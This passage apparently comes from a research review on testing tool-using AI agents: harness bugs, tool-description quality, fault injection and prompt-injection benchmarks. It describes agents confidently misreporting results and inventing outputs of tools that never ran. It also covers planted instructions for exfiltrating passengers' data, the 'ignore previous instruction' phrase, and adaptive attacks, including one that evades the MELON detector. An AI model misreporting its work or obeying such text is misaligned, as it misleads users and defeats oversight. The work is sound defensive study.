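Users in Chen and colleagues' data mostly wanted changes to the harness. For 168 of the 255 bugs, they either wrote a fix for the harness or complained about it. The developers merged a harness fix for 62 bugs and blamed the model for 39. They discussed another 116 without making clear what needed fixing, and did not respond to the remaining 38.

How often developers fixed the harness or blamed the model varied greatly with the type of bug. For unexpected tool arguments, they merged 22 harness fixes and blamed the model five times. A harness can check an argument before running a tool, as Gemini-CLI now does when a file path is missing. For disregarded instructions, there were 11 harness fixes, and developers blamed the model 22 times. Ordinary code can't easily determine whether a fluent answer has followed an instruction.

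In Codex issue 5807, the agent overwrote a user's changes to a file without asking. The user proposed that the harness record each file's version and check it before applying an edit. An OpenAI developer replied that the company had tried this and that the problem "needs to be addressed at the model level". In issue 10828, the agent said it was still working, but its turn had already ended and nothing more happened. A user asked for a notice whenever a run stops unexpectedly. The developer answered that there was little to do except improve the model through training.

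The user has the better argument in the second case. Training may make the false announcement rarer, but the harness can detect when a turn has ended and display that regardless of what the model writes. The first case is harder to judge from outside because OpenAI says it had already tried the proposed check.

These counts record who made or promised a repair, not who caused the bug. For example, one merged LangChain fix changed the harness to remove the label `SQLQuery:`, which the model had mistakenly written in front of a database query. The researchers counted every merged change as a harness fix, even if a developer had blamed the model in the discussion.

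Users and developers openly disagreed in only 19 cases, with users asking for a harness repair and developers attributing the problem to the model. More often, nobody settled whether the harness or the model was at fault. Users wrote fixes for 114 bugs, and developers merged 43 of them.

Chen and colleagues recommend saving the model output that triggered a bug and replaying it to the harness, so that developers can test a harness repair without waiting for the model to repeat its mistake. Replay doesn't show whether the model should have produced that output, and the source of a fault may not be obvious even to a company that runs both the model and the harness. When OpenAI investigated complaints about Codex, it planned to audit infrastructure changes, run extra evaluations and move its own employees to the customers' setup, according to its report *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*.

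### When the host runs a different tool

A host can also run a different tool from the one the model chose. Li and Gao compared the model's logged choices with the calls that each of their four MCP hosts made. In one experiment, two servers each offered a tool named `send_email`. The host Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, prefixed each tool's name with its server's name so the model could tell them apart. The model chose the second server's tool, but Cursor ran the first server's. It always ran whichever tool came first in the list, and the result was a normal success message. Li and Gao reported this to Cursor, which classified it as a functional issue.

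The bug would disrupt a security test. If the model chose a hostile tool and the host ran a harmless one with the same name, the attack would fail even though the model had chosen the hostile tool. In the reverse case, the hostile tool would run even though the model had chosen the harmless one. A trajectory that recorded only the model's requests would mislead in both cases, so a tester also needs the host's record of which server received the call.

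All four hosts mishandled tools that no longer existed. When a user removes a server, its tools disappear from the current list but may remain in the saved conversation. If the model picks one of these tools, the host tries to run it anyway. The call fails, and the error message may then lead the model to choose a wrong tool. Li and Gao ran each combination of host and model five times, which is enough to show that the failure happens but too few to estimate how often.

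A tool's result can also change after it reaches the agent's software. *Localizing Post-Wire Semantic Changes in MCP Agent Frameworks* (2026) deals with such changes. One bug report it cites is about a LangChain adapter that ignored the field in which MCP servers return structured data. In such a case, the server would log a complete answer that the model never received in full.

Li and Gao also collected 67,057 server listings from six public registries in mid-2025. Their scanner flagged 833 servers with exploitable flaws in their code, and a manual check of 41 of these confirmed 37. It flagged only 18 servers for suspicious tool descriptions, and most of those were demonstrations of an attack. This low number is weak evidence that hostile descriptions are rare, because the scanner searches for phrases such as "ignore previous instruction" and labels meant to draw attention, such as `<important>`,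 and would miss a harmful instruction in ordinary words.

Five of the 18 servers had descriptions that direct the model to other tools, with no sign of bad intent. One email server's description of `list_emails` includes an instruction to remove a message from the inbox with `mark_email_as_handled`. If another server offered a tool with that name and came first in the list, Cursor would run the other server's tool. Both the misplaced instruction and Cursor's bug would contribute to the failure.

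The server behind a link can also change. Li and Gao found 516 listings that pointed to GitHub accounts whose names anyone could register. An attacker who registered such a name could put a different server behind the same link, and earlier tests of the original would no longer apply.

### Most tool descriptions leave something out

*Model Context Protocol (MCP) Tool Descriptions Are Smelly!* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined the descriptions of 856 tools on 103 MCP servers. It looked for *smells*, programmers' term for signs of weakness that are not necessarily errors. Three language models scored each description from 1 to 5 on six criteria: its purpose, guidance on use, limitations, explanation of parameters, completeness and examples. An average score below 3 on any criterion counted as a smell.

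By this measure, 97.1% of the descriptions had at least one smell. About 90% did not adequately state the tool's limitations, and 56% did not make its purpose clear. Servers maintained by companies such as PayPal and Microsoft showed no statistically significant difference from volunteers' servers on any point. PayPal's entire description of one tool was "Creates PayPal Invoice Link."

The 97.1% figure overstates the problem, because a description can fail just for lacking good examples, and the same study found that removing examples did not significantly reduce agents' success. The 56% figure is more informative, because a model that can't tell what a tool does may choose the wrong one.

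Hasan and colleagues illustrate the harm with a tool for historical share prices. Its description called for either a `period` or a start and end, but did not name the date arguments or give their format. In their scenario, an agent that is asked about one month requests several years of prices. The answer may still be right, but the run costs more and fills the context with unnecessary data. A version of the server that named `start_date` and `end_date` and specified their format solved the problem.

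To measure the effect of better tool descriptions, the researchers had a model rewrite them and ran four agents on 231 tasks. Overall success rose by 0.6 (GLM-4.5) to 11.3 (GPT-4.1) percentage points, with a median of 5.85. Across the 24 combinations of four models and six subject areas, success rose in 13 and fell in four.

Those four declines are weak evidence that fuller descriptions do harm. Three are differences of a single task, well within the variation between identical runs. The fourth, GLM-4.5's fall from 15 to 10 of 55 web-search tasks, may be due to a change of search server rather than the new descriptions, because the earlier score came from a previous study that used a different server.

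The rewritten descriptions also made agents take more steps, with a median increase of 67%. Some runs met most of a task's requirements but reached the benchmark's step limit before finishing. A tester who looked only at the pass rate could mistake these unfinished runs for a lack of ability.

Rewriting a tool's description can also introduce new problems. The model that rewrote the share-price tool's description added a confusing remark about a contradiction that "requires disambiguation". GPT-4.1 solved 23 of 40 finance tasks with the full descriptions and 27 with only the purpose and guidance. Hasan and colleagues think that such ambiguous text contributed to the lower score, although a difference of four tasks could also be due to chance.

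Longer descriptions also take up more of the context. *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (2026) notes that MCP doesn't specify how much of this text the model must receive, and that existing software generally includes all of it. *An Empirical Study of Agent Developer Practices in AI Agent Frameworks* (2025) analysed 399 pieces of user feedback on MCP and found complaints about tools that failed because their descriptions were too long. Users reported prompts of about 11,700 tokens, of which MCP instructions made up 40%.

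The wording of one tool's description can also affect how often a model uses other tools. In *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues found that some edits to a tool's description greatly increased a model's use of that tool over competing ones. A team may therefore need to rerun its tests when a server changes a tool's description, even if no code has changed.

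### Testing the documentation automatically

*ToolFuzz* (Milev, Balunović and colleagues, 2025) presents an automated way to find such problems. It builds on *fuzzing*, which means feeding a program many random or partly random inputs to make it fail. Purely random text is a poor test of an agent because users don't write that way, so ToolFuzz turns its inputs into realistic requests.

To find crashes, ToolFuzz first looks for arguments that break the tool when it is called without the agent. For example, a map-search tool rejected any query of 100 characters or more, a limit its description did not mention. A language model then writes a user request that would naturally lead to such an argument, in this case a request to locate a very long address. ToolFuzz gives the request to the agent and records whether the tool fails, which needs no further judgement because the failure is visible.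 In tests on 32 LangChain tools and a set of specially written ones, 999 of its 3,297 requests caused an error.

Wrong answers are harder to detect because ToolFuzz doesn't know the right ones. It writes several versions of the same request and applies three checks:

1. It compares the arguments that the agent passes to the tool.
2. It compares the results that the tool returns.
3. It has a language model compare the agent's answers with an expected answer, which comes from a majority vote among model-written answers.

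ToolFuzz reports a problem only if all three checks fail. In the map example, a search for a "supermarket near San Jose, USA" returned ten results, while one for a "grocery store near San Jose" returned none. The tool's description didn't mention that the code sent queries containing certain words, including "supermarket", to a search of buildings and all others to a search of natural features.

In another case, an agent searched PubMed, a database of medical papers, for cancer papers from 2020 and received one from 2024. It had added "2020" to the search words because the tool's description did not explain how to search by date. When Milev and colleagues added the correct format to the description, the agent found a paper from 2020. Someone who saw only the first answer might have blamed the model for a fault in the tool's description.

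These checks also produce many false alarms. The researchers examined all 1,156 requests that ToolFuzz had flagged for wrong answers and found that 622 were real problems. Asking a language model to write test requests and judge the answers did much worse, with 11 real problems among 124 alarms. ToolFuzz is therefore useful for finding faults, but a person still has to review the requests it flags.

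The reports did help with repairs. Milev and colleagues gave them to a model that rewrote the descriptions, and the agent's pass rate on file-management tasks with a command-line tool rose from 21.5% to 30.4%. Rewriting the descriptions without the reports raised it to 25.4%. The agent still failed most of the tasks, so unclear documentation was only part of the problem.

ToolFuzz can miss an error that occurs every time. If the airline's agent wrote 5 June as 05/06 in every version of a request, the arguments would match, the first check would pass, and ToolFuzz would report nothing, even if the server booked every passenger for 6 May.

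## Experiments with faulty tools

Experiments can show how often agents fail, which bug reports can't. In *fault injection*, testers deliberately break a tool or falsify its result and record how the agent responds. Because they choose the fault, they know which step it affected and what the tool should have returned.

### Falsifying one response

Mazumder and Lia (2026), in *AgentCheck*, present a program that sits between an agent and its MCP server and changes one response at a time. For the airline's agent, a test of out-of-date flight information would work like this:

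1. The agent completes the task with the real tools. AgentCheck stores every response, along with the tool's name, the arguments and the call's position in the run.
2. The agent starts the task again. When it makes a call that matches a stored one, AgentCheck returns the stored response, except at one chosen call, where it returns a falsified version. Here, `search_flights` returns last week's timetable.
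3. The false timetable may lead the agent to make calls that it didn't make the first time. AgentCheck sends these to the real tools.
4. The developer adds a possible fix and runs the agent against the same fault. AgentCheck confirms the fix if every check that failed before now passes.

AgentCheck has 12 types of fault, with ten scenarios for each. Four types are visible failures: timeouts, server errors, permission refusals and changed field names. Another four return stale, contradictory, off-topic or empty data without an error. The rest are hostile content from an attacker. Mazumder and Lia tested four models in five configurations, because one model ran in two harnesses. One of these was ReAct, in which the model alternates between written reasoning and tool calls.

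| Agent | Visible failures (of 40) | Bad data (of 40) | Hostile content (of 40) | Passed (of 120) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 39 | 29 | 37 | 105 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, ReAct | 40 | 19 | 37 | 96 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, plain tool calls | 40 | 19 | 37 | 96 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 39 | 15 | 35 | 89 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26 | 13 | 38 | 77 |

Every agent did worst when tools returned bad data. In one scenario, the user asks for India's current population and the tool returns the 2011 census figure of 1.21 billion, with the year attached. Three of the five agents presented this as the current figure. The researchers wrote the bad-data scenarios themselves and advise treating the finding as a hypothesis.

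The researchers then tried several fixes for Llama, the weakest agent. With timeouts, automatically repeating a failed call raised its passes from 3 of 10 to all 10. With stale data, it passed only 3 or 4 of 10 whichever fix they tried, because a stale answer doesn't produce an error for the software to react to.

The success with timeouts calls for some caution because AgentCheck falsifies only one numbered call, so the second attempt gets the genuine response. Retrying also raised Llama's passes on permission refusals from 3 to 10, although a server that refuses permission once will usually refuse it again. The experiment therefore shows that retrying helps when the problem is gone by the next attempt.

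A fix can also appear to work when the improvement is due to chance. Llama passed 77 scenarios in the main comparison but 72 when the researchers ran it again, still without fixes, as a baseline. On server errors, it passed 8 scenarios in the first run and 5 in the second. A filter that removes planted instructions appeared to raise the server-error result from 5 to 10, though the filter has no obvious way of helping with those errors. The model's output can vary even when the tools' responses are replayed, so a developer needs several runs with and without a fix to tell whether it works.

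### What replay can hold still

Programmers used record and replay long before AI agents. *Get Experience from Practice* (2025) describes the usual method, in which software logs the inputs that vary between runs and later feeds them back at the same points to reproduce the original run. If an agent's run is recorded today and replayed next month, its flight search returns the same list.

But a recording contains only the calls that the agent made. If a new version of the airline's agent also searches for flights on 6 June, the recording has no response for that search. AgentCheck then calls the real tool, whose data may not match the recording. Suppose the agent repeats its recorded call to `change_flight` and then makes a new call to read the reservation and check the change. The repeated call returns a stored success message without changing anything. If the testers reset the database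 after the first run, the agent will find the old flight, so replay itself has produced a false success message. Mazumder and Lia recommend read-only or isolated test servers. Read-only tools avoid this problem, but testers can't use them to test an agent whose job is to change bookings.

Chawla and Koul (2026) take a stricter approach in *Chronicle*. Their software records each model call, tool call and routing decision. In their method, *cut-point replay*, the developer chooses which recorded steps to replay and which to run live with new code. In one of their examples, an agent was asked to sell about $1,000 of stock but sold 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000. The developer then added a spending limit to the trading tool and wanted to know whether it would have stopped the sale.

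Replaying every step can't show whether a new limit in the tool would stop the faulty order, because the recording returns the completed sale either way. Chronicle instead replays the model's first output, which contains the faulty order, and runs the new tool on it. For all six incidents that Chawla and Koul built, this kind of test failed on the old code and passed on the repaired code, while a test that replayed every step failed on both.

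When the agent calls a replayed step more or fewer times than in the recording, Chronicle stops with an error and the developer has to make a new recording. This prevents a silent mismatch, but a repair can break its own test by changing the agent's path. The check does not detect calls that only change order.

A recording also tests only one input. Chawla and Koul made 192 small changes to the repaired tools, and their tests caught 51. No test based on these recordings could have caught another 110, mostly because they affected code that the recorded input never reached or didn't change the tool's decision on that input. The remaining 31 changed details such as a status label but still blocked the unsafe action. The experiments show that the mechanism works on six short incidents with simulated models, but they don't test how well it handles a real model's variation. Chronicle also can't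 yet reproduce an exception at a replayed step, so it can't be used for many incidents that begin with a tool crashing.

### Different definitions of success

Other researchers build the tools as well as the faults, which gives them many tasks with known answers. *Beyond Function Calling* (Tian, Shi and colleagues, 2026) presents ToolBench-X, in which there is always a way to reach the right answer despite the faults. *ToolMisuseBench* (Sigdel and Baral, 2026) gives each task a repeatable fault plan and a limit on tool calls. Gupta makes calls fail at random in ReliabilityBench, which also rewords requests. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) uses a test system called RetryRealistic to inject faults into work on real files and databases.

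| Study | Faults | Scale | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazumder and Lia | One false response per run | 120 scenarios, 5 agents | Passing checks specific to the fault, such as reporting it |
| Tian and colleagues | Five kinds, all recoverable | 1,106 tasks, 12 models | The right final answer |
| Sigdel and Baral | Fixed plan for each task | 1,000 test tasks, 3 rule-based programs | The right final state and enough successful calls |
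| Gupta | Random at each call | 20 tasks, 1,280 runs | The right final state |
| Kaynar and colleagues | Nine kinds, some permanent | 30 tasks, 2,100 runs with faults | The right answer, with honest failures counted separately |

The scoring rule in the last column can decide the result. When Kaynar and colleagues' agents were refused permission, they found the right answer in 6.6% of runs and honestly reported failure in 78.1%. AgentCheck's rule would pass most of these runs, whereas a benchmark that requires a completed task would fail them. ToolMisuseBench requires completion, and its three test programs completed none of the tasks with permission refusals or rate limits. They completed about half of those with timeouts or changed argument formats, for an overall score of 25%. Since the programs follow fixed rules, this score reflects the benchmark's mix of faults and can't be used to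 judge language models.

In ToolBench-X, the best of the 12 models solved only 51.3% of the tasks with faulty tools, and GPT-5.4 solved 45.3%. The faults were a bigger obstacle than the tasks themselves. On a sample of 200 tasks, five models scored roughly 35 to 50 percentage points higher when the tools worked.

Tian and colleagues then had these models retry the tasks they had failed. Ten extra rounds of interaction raised the success rate by 3.5 to 11.5 percentage points, and a short explanation of what was wrong with the tools raised it by 25.5 to 35.5. So the models could often work around a fault once it was explained, but had not identified it themselves. Both gains depended on the researchers using the known answers to determine which runs had failed, which is help a deployed agent doesn't get.

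ReliabilityBench offers weaker evidence about faults. Its main result, a fall in success from 96.9% to 88.1%, comes from rewording the requests rather than from tool faults. Gupta also reports that a ReAct agent recovered from 38 of 47 faults, while an agent that reflects on its failures recovered from 35 of 52. That difference could easily be due to chance, and all the runs come from the same 20 tasks.

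### Data that looks complete

Kaynar and colleagues provide the clearest evidence of why some faults are worse than others. Of their runs with faults, 45.6% ended in a right answer, 37.1% in an honest failure and 17.3% in a confident wrong answer. The rate of confident wrong answers ranged from 5.5% for DeepSeek-V4 to 25.9% for Llama 3.1 8B. Truncated data was the worst fault, with 38.3% wrong answers. In one case, a tool returned half the rows of a sales table, and the agent reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750.

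To separate the effect of a fault's content from that of its position, the researchers kept the tool and the affected call the same and varied only the response. Agents gave confident wrong answers in 35.2% of runs with truncated data, 19.8% with an empty result and 16.0% with an explicit refusal. An instruction never to invent values reduced wrong answers overall, from 17.3% to 13.7%, but didn't help with truncated data, because nothing in the agent's context showed that the table it was adding up was incomplete.

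The 38.3% figure may understate the danger, because some of the 324 truncated-data runs contained no effective fault. In 17 of them, the agent never made the call that would have triggered the fault. In another 84, the call returned something that truncation could not change, such as a single row. About 124 runs ended in a wrong answer. If all 124 came from the 223 runs with altered data, the rate among those runs would be 56%. A tester has to check that the fault took effect before counting a good answer as resilience, just as a tester has to check that planted text reached the model.

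### When a tool falsely reports success

An agent that relies on a false result may have ignored evidence against it or never seen any. In *SSCBench*, He, Dong and colleagues (2026) designed an experiment to distinguish these cases. They injected four faults into τ-bench's airline and retail tasks, with 30 cases of each. For every case, they first showed that an agent could discover the truth through ordinary tool calls before it had to use the false information.

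The experiments comprised 1,191 runs across five models: DeepSeek Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Terra, and Claude Sonnet 5. A model faced a fault only if it had already solved the same task with working tools. The first three models ran each case up to three times, and the table uses the first run of each case.

| Fault | Where the agent could find the truth | Runs that relied on the false information |
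|---|---|---|
| A return flight's date is too early | The outbound date in the same response | 149 of 149 |
| A payment has the wrong type | The payment's identifier in the same response | 89 of 150 |
| An ordered item has the wrong option | The product record | 47 of 58 |
| An update fails but the tool reports success | The reservation, if the agent reads it again | 101 of 141 |

With the wrong return date, every agent relied on an impossible itinerary even though the evidence against it was already in the agent's context. With the last fault, the agent sees the evidence only if it looks for it. The tool reports that it has changed the reservation, and the agent can either tell the customer so or read the reservation first.

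Agents relied on the false success message in 101 of the 141 runs. He and colleagues' figures for each model show that agents saw the unchanged reservation first in 57 runs and still relied on the message in 17 of those (30%). They relied on it in all of the other 84 runs, seeing the reservation only afterwards in 27 and never seeing it in 57.

The overall failure rate of 72% therefore combines failing to check with disregarding the result of a check. GPT-5.6 Luna read the reservation in time in all 29 of its runs and relied on the false message once. DeepSeek V4 Pro never read the reservation and relied on the message in all 30 of its runs, so these results can't show whether it would heed the evidence if it did check. The 72% is still the figure that matters for the airline's customers, because they get a false confirmation either way.

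Whether an agent checks also depends on the interface. He and colleagues removed a cue that encouraged agents to reread the reservation, and compared 115 pairs of runs by four of the models. The number of runs that reread the reservation fell from 61 to 18, and none of those 18 did so before using the false information. The number that relied on the false information rose from 76 to all 115. A developer who removed that cue while tidying a tool's output could turn a fairly careful agent into one that never checks in time, without changing the model.

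Agents that saw the truth later usually corrected themselves. In 26 of the 27 runs where the evidence came late, the agent no longer stood by the false message at the end. Of the 17 runs where the evidence came early and the agent relied on the message anyway, 14 ended with the agent still endorsing it. A later correction doesn't undo what the agent has already done, such as telling a customer that her flight has changed.

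Whether the agent is at fault for trusting the message is debatable. According to the tool's documentation, a success message means the update is complete, and ordinary programs routinely rely on such guarantees. An agent that reread every record after every change would be slower and more expensive. Checking is most justified when a false confirmation would cause serious problems and rereading the record is easy, as with a flight reservation.

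### Faults between the model and the tool

The experiments described so far falsify what a tool returns, but a fault can also alter the call before it reaches the tool. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) replaced one argument in an agent's first tool call after the model had written it, such as changing London to Manchester in a weather request. The new value was valid, so the tool accepted it.

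Across 1,085 pairs of runs with seven older models, this raised the error rate from 52.4% to 74.5%, an increase of 22.0 points. Where the tool calls ran without errors, the increase was 44.7 points. The agents could have noticed that the result was for the wrong city and asked again, but they rarely did.

Gemini 2.0 Flash had an increase of only 0.6 points, but the harness executed no tool call in 165 of its 175 runs with the fault, so there was usually nothing to corrupt. The model had written a tool call and a final answer in the same output. The harness gave priority to the final answer and ended the run without executing the call, so the user received an invented tool result. In an earlier version of the paper, Gurram had treated this behaviour as resistance to the fault.

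Other models did the same less often. Depending on the model, between 0% and 42.5% of runs contained invented results from tools that had never run. These rates depend on the harness as well as the model. Qwen2.5-14B made tool calls in 61% of runs with this harness and in 93.5% with the interface built for tool calls. A harness that stopped the model's output after each tool call would probably prevent many of the invented results.

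Real harnesses also alter calls by accident. In *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 47,828 commands that Claude Code and Codex had run for six developers on Windows. A command passes through several programs before it runs, and each can misread quotation marks, backslashes or long text. For example, `console.log("test")` can arrive as `console.log(test)`, which refers to a variable named `test` instead of the text "test".

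Rerunning old commands would have been unsafe, so the researchers sent them along the same route to a program that only reports what it receives. Claude Code's Bash tool altered 12.0% of 7,491 Bash commands that contained code, escape sequences or long text. Across both agents and all commands, including simple ones, about 2.5% were altered. When the alteration affected backslashes, the wrong command ran without an error message 80.7% of the time.

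The problem occurs mostly on Windows and when commands are started in unusual ways. On Linux, all 161,214 Codex commands from one outside group of sessions arrived intact. But each of the ten harnesses the researchers examined altered some command in at least one setup.

Changing how arguments reach the tools can reverse a comparison between models. On 135 multi-step tasks, Qwen2.5-72B solved 29 more than Hermes-3 when both models' arguments went directly to the tools. When the models used a Windows command line instead, Qwen2.5-72B solved two fewer than Hermes-3 with one version of the command line and three fewer with another.

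One fault can also hide another. On one of these routes, two separate faults caused 69 failures. Repairing only the first fixed 31 of them, repairing only the second fixed none, and repairing both fixed all 69. A developer who repaired the second fault first would have seen no improvement and might have concluded that this fault was harmless.

Replay can miss these faults if it bypasses the part of the route that causes them. Yang and colleagues tried an existing method that replays commands from a temporary file, bypassing the first program on the route but not the later ones. The method detected 51 of the 137 failures that the route caused.

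### Finding the first error automatically

Reading trajectories takes people a long time, so researchers often use a language model instead. A study by He and colleagues compared several automatic methods with human reviewers on 120 runs with faults. Three people reviewed the runs independently. In 86 runs, all three identified a step where the agent first relied on the false information, and they chose the same step in 84 of those. The best automatic method, an adapted version of the diagnostic tool AgentRx, found the right step in 51% of the runs where the agent had relied on the false information.

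AgentRx recognised that the agent had relied on false information in at least 90% of cases where contrary evidence appeared at some point in the run, but in only 9% of cases where none appeared. When a tool falsely reports success and nobody checks, the trajectory looks just like one in which the update worked, so the judge has little evidence of the fault. AgentRx also reported reliance in 16 of 30 runs where the agent had not relied on the injected fault.

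A panel of three model judges also missed most of the damage in Gurram's experiment. On the same pairs of runs, the panel put the effect of the wrong argument at 2.5 points instead of 22.0, mainly because its reference texts described the tasks without giving the answers.

When a command is altered on its way to the shell, the trajectory contains the command the model wrote and the error that came back, but not the decisive evidence, which is the text the shell received. Yang and colleagues gave 102 failed calls to a model judge, which attributed 97 of them to the model. Human annotators traced 56 of the 102 to the route between the model and the shell. Comparing the sent and received text, without a language model, correctly identified 54 of those 56 and wrongly attributed one other failure to the route.

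## Experiments with planted instructions

A test with hostile text has to answer two questions: whether the agent obeyed the text, and whether it still did the user's job. Suppose the airline's testers want to know whether someone could use the remarks field to steal passengers' details. They need four things:

1. A user task, such as moving a customer to the 9:15 flight.
2. A planted text in the remarks field that tells the agent to email the passenger's details to an outside address.
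3. A check on the attacker's goal, which looks for that email in the outbox.
4. A check on the user's task, which looks for the 9:15 flight in the reservation.

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used test built on this plan. It simulates four settings (office software, the messaging service Slack, travel booking and banking) with a total of 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals. It pairs each user task with every attacker goal in the same setting. Banking has 16 tasks and 9 goals, which makes 144 pairs, and the four settings together have 629.

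Ordinary code performs both checks by inspecting the simulated accounts after the run. The researchers did not use a language model as the judge because planted text that fools the agent might fool the judge too. Each user task comes with a list of tool calls that solve it, so testers can put the planted text where the agent will have to look.

The two checks give four possible outcomes:

| | Flight moved | Flight not moved |
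|---|---|---|
| Details emailed | The attack worked, and the customer may notice nothing | The attack worked and pushed the task aside |
| No email | The attack failed and the agent did its job | The agent may have refused, lost its way or met a broken tool |

The *attack success rate* is the share of runs in the top row. *Utility under attack* is the share in the lower left cell, and *benign utility* is the share of user tasks the agent completes when nobody attacks. An agent that does nothing has the best possible attack success rate, 0%, so the rate means little without the other two figures.

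None of the 2024 models solved more than 66% of the tasks, even without an attack. The more capable models tended to be easier to attack, probably because weaker ones often failed to complete the attacker's goal after following the planted instructions. One goal was to book the most expensive hotel in Paris and email the user's personal information to the attacker. GPT-4o never did both, but it often did one, which the check counts as a failed attack.

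### Leaving out the runs that made no sense

*InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024), published a few months earlier, is a simpler test. It gives the model a tool result that already contains the planted text, as if the agent had just made the right call, and checks what the model does next. It has 1,054 cases, which pair 17 user requests with 62 attacker instructions. The model always receives the planted text, but the test can't show whether a real agent would have reached it.

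Many of the models produced outputs that the harness couldn't use. They broke the required format, repeated the call they had supposedly just made, or wrote nothing of substance. Zhan and colleagues classed these outputs as invalid and calculated two attack success rates (ASRs). *ASR-all* divides the number of successful attacks by the number of all outputs, and *ASR-valid* divides it by the number of valid outputs. The main results use ASR-valid and exclude any agent that had half or more of its outputs classed as invalid.

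ASR-valid is an early way to keep broken runs from being counted as resistance, but it can also exclude runs in which the model did resist. If a model finds the tool's result suspicious and runs the search again, its output counts as invalid because it repeated a call, even though it didn't obey the planted instruction. This can make the model look easier to fool than it is. The two rates, together with the share of valid outputs, give a fairer picture than either rate alone.

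The attacks can also be defective. GPT-4 wrote the first drafts of the attacker's instructions, and about 30% lacked a detail that the attacker's tool required. One told the agent to sell some Bitcoin without naming the currency to sell it for. The agent would have had to ask, so the attack would have failed, and the test would have wrongly recorded that the model resisted it. Zhan and colleagues filled in the missing details by hand.

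A test can also overcount successful attacks. *System-Level Defense against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2024) notes that a model in InjecAgent may choose the attacker's tool even when nobody has planted an instruction, and adds two unrelated tools to the list to make this less likely. A more direct precaution is to run every case once without the planted text and count how often the model chooses the attacker's tool anyway.

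A ReAct agent built on GPT-4 followed the planted instruction in 23.6% of valid outputs. Preceding that instruction with a standard line telling the model to disregard everything earlier raised the rate to 47.0%. For Claude 2, the same line lowered the rate from 11.4% to 3.4%, perhaps because such forceful wording made the model more likely to detect the attack. A test with fixed text therefore measures how well one wording works on one model, while an attacker who saw it fail would try another wording.

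### When the attacker can try again

Debenedetti and colleagues did not intend AgentDojo's built-in attacks to be a sufficient test of a defence. They pointed out that it is very easy to build a defence that stops any particular attack, and that only an *adaptive* attack, one that the attacker revises based on how the defended system responds, can test it properly. Many later defences were still tested only on fixed attack texts.

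*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve published defences with adaptive attacks. Two of the twelve mainly guard against *jailbreaks*, in which the user tries to misuse the model, and most of the others deal with prompt injection. In each automated attack, a program proposes texts, scores them by the defended system's response, and uses the best to produce the next batch. The researchers also held an online competition in which more than 500 people looked for attacks by hand.

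Attack success rates were originally reported as near zero for most of the defences. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Two of the simplest defences are *spotlighting*, which marks off tool results with special characters, and *prompt sandwiching*, which repeats the user's request after each tool result. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded against these two as little as 1% of the time, while the adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against MetaSecAlign, which trains the model to ignore instructions in tool results, the adaptive search raised the success rate from 2% to 96%.

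The defence MELON is easier to evade for an attacker who knows how it works. MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a request to summarise the tool results. If the same tool call appears in both runs, it must have come from the tool results, so MELON raises an alarm. A search for attacks that used no information about this design succeeded 76% of the time. A search that used this information soon found texts containing instructions to take the harmful action only when the model isn't summarising, and the success rate reached 95%.

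These figures show that the defences can be broken, as Nasr and colleagues set out to demonstrate. They assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, and they warn against comparing the rates across defences because the tests differ. The human results also need careful interpretation, because a scenario counted as broken if any one of hundreds of competitors succeeded. By that measure, the competitors broke every scenario in a selected set, while the automated search broke 69%.

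In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tried an attacker that needs far fewer resources. It sees only whether its text worked, and it doesn't know which defence it faces. In each round, the language model Gemini 3.1 Pro receives a ranking of the texts tried so far, diagnoses why they worked or failed, and writes one new text. The test places that text where the agent will read it during several different user tasks and counts how many times the agent obeys. After six rounds, the best new text becomes the attack.

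Ma and colleagues tested ten defences on five models. The table gives some of the results for an agent built on GPT-4o-mini.

| Defence | What it does | Fixed attack | AutoDojo |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | A classifier blocks suspicious tool results | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| ProtectAI | Another classifier of the same kind | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter | A language model removes planted instructions | 12.6% | 33.4% |
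| DRIFT | Limits tool calls to a plan based on the user's request | 2.6% | 6.4% |

Nasr and colleagues had broken PIGuard 71% of the time, using a different set-up and an attacker that could see the classifier's confidence score. Both figures come from adaptive attacks and are lower bounds, since a better attacker could break PIGuard more often.

A low attack success rate may also have nothing to do with the defence. The fixed attack succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 only 0.3% of the time with no defence, so any defence added to that model would have looked nearly perfect. AutoDojo sometimes did worse than the fixed attack, mainly against weak defences, because its rules require a text that differs from all its starting texts. Testers should therefore run both attacks and use the higher success rate.

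The attack success rate also depends on how precise the user's request is. Ma and colleagues sorted the tasks by how much the user leaves for outside text to decide, from requests that give every detail, such as a full new address, to requests to do whatever is on a to-do list at some web address. With PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini, AutoDojo succeeded in 17.3% of the fully specified cases and 54.2% of the open-ended ones. A planted instruction on a to-do list doesn't have to look out of place, since the user has asked the agent to follow what it finds there. A test made up of precise requests will therefore understate the risk for people who give agents open-ended ones.

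He, Wang and colleagues (2026) made a third comparison in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*. For each of seven defences on the small model Qwen3-4B, they recorded the highest success rate of any fixed attack and of any adaptive attack. Averaged across the defences, the highest rate was 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. On Llama-3.1-8B, the average was 11.5 percentage points higher for adaptive attacks.

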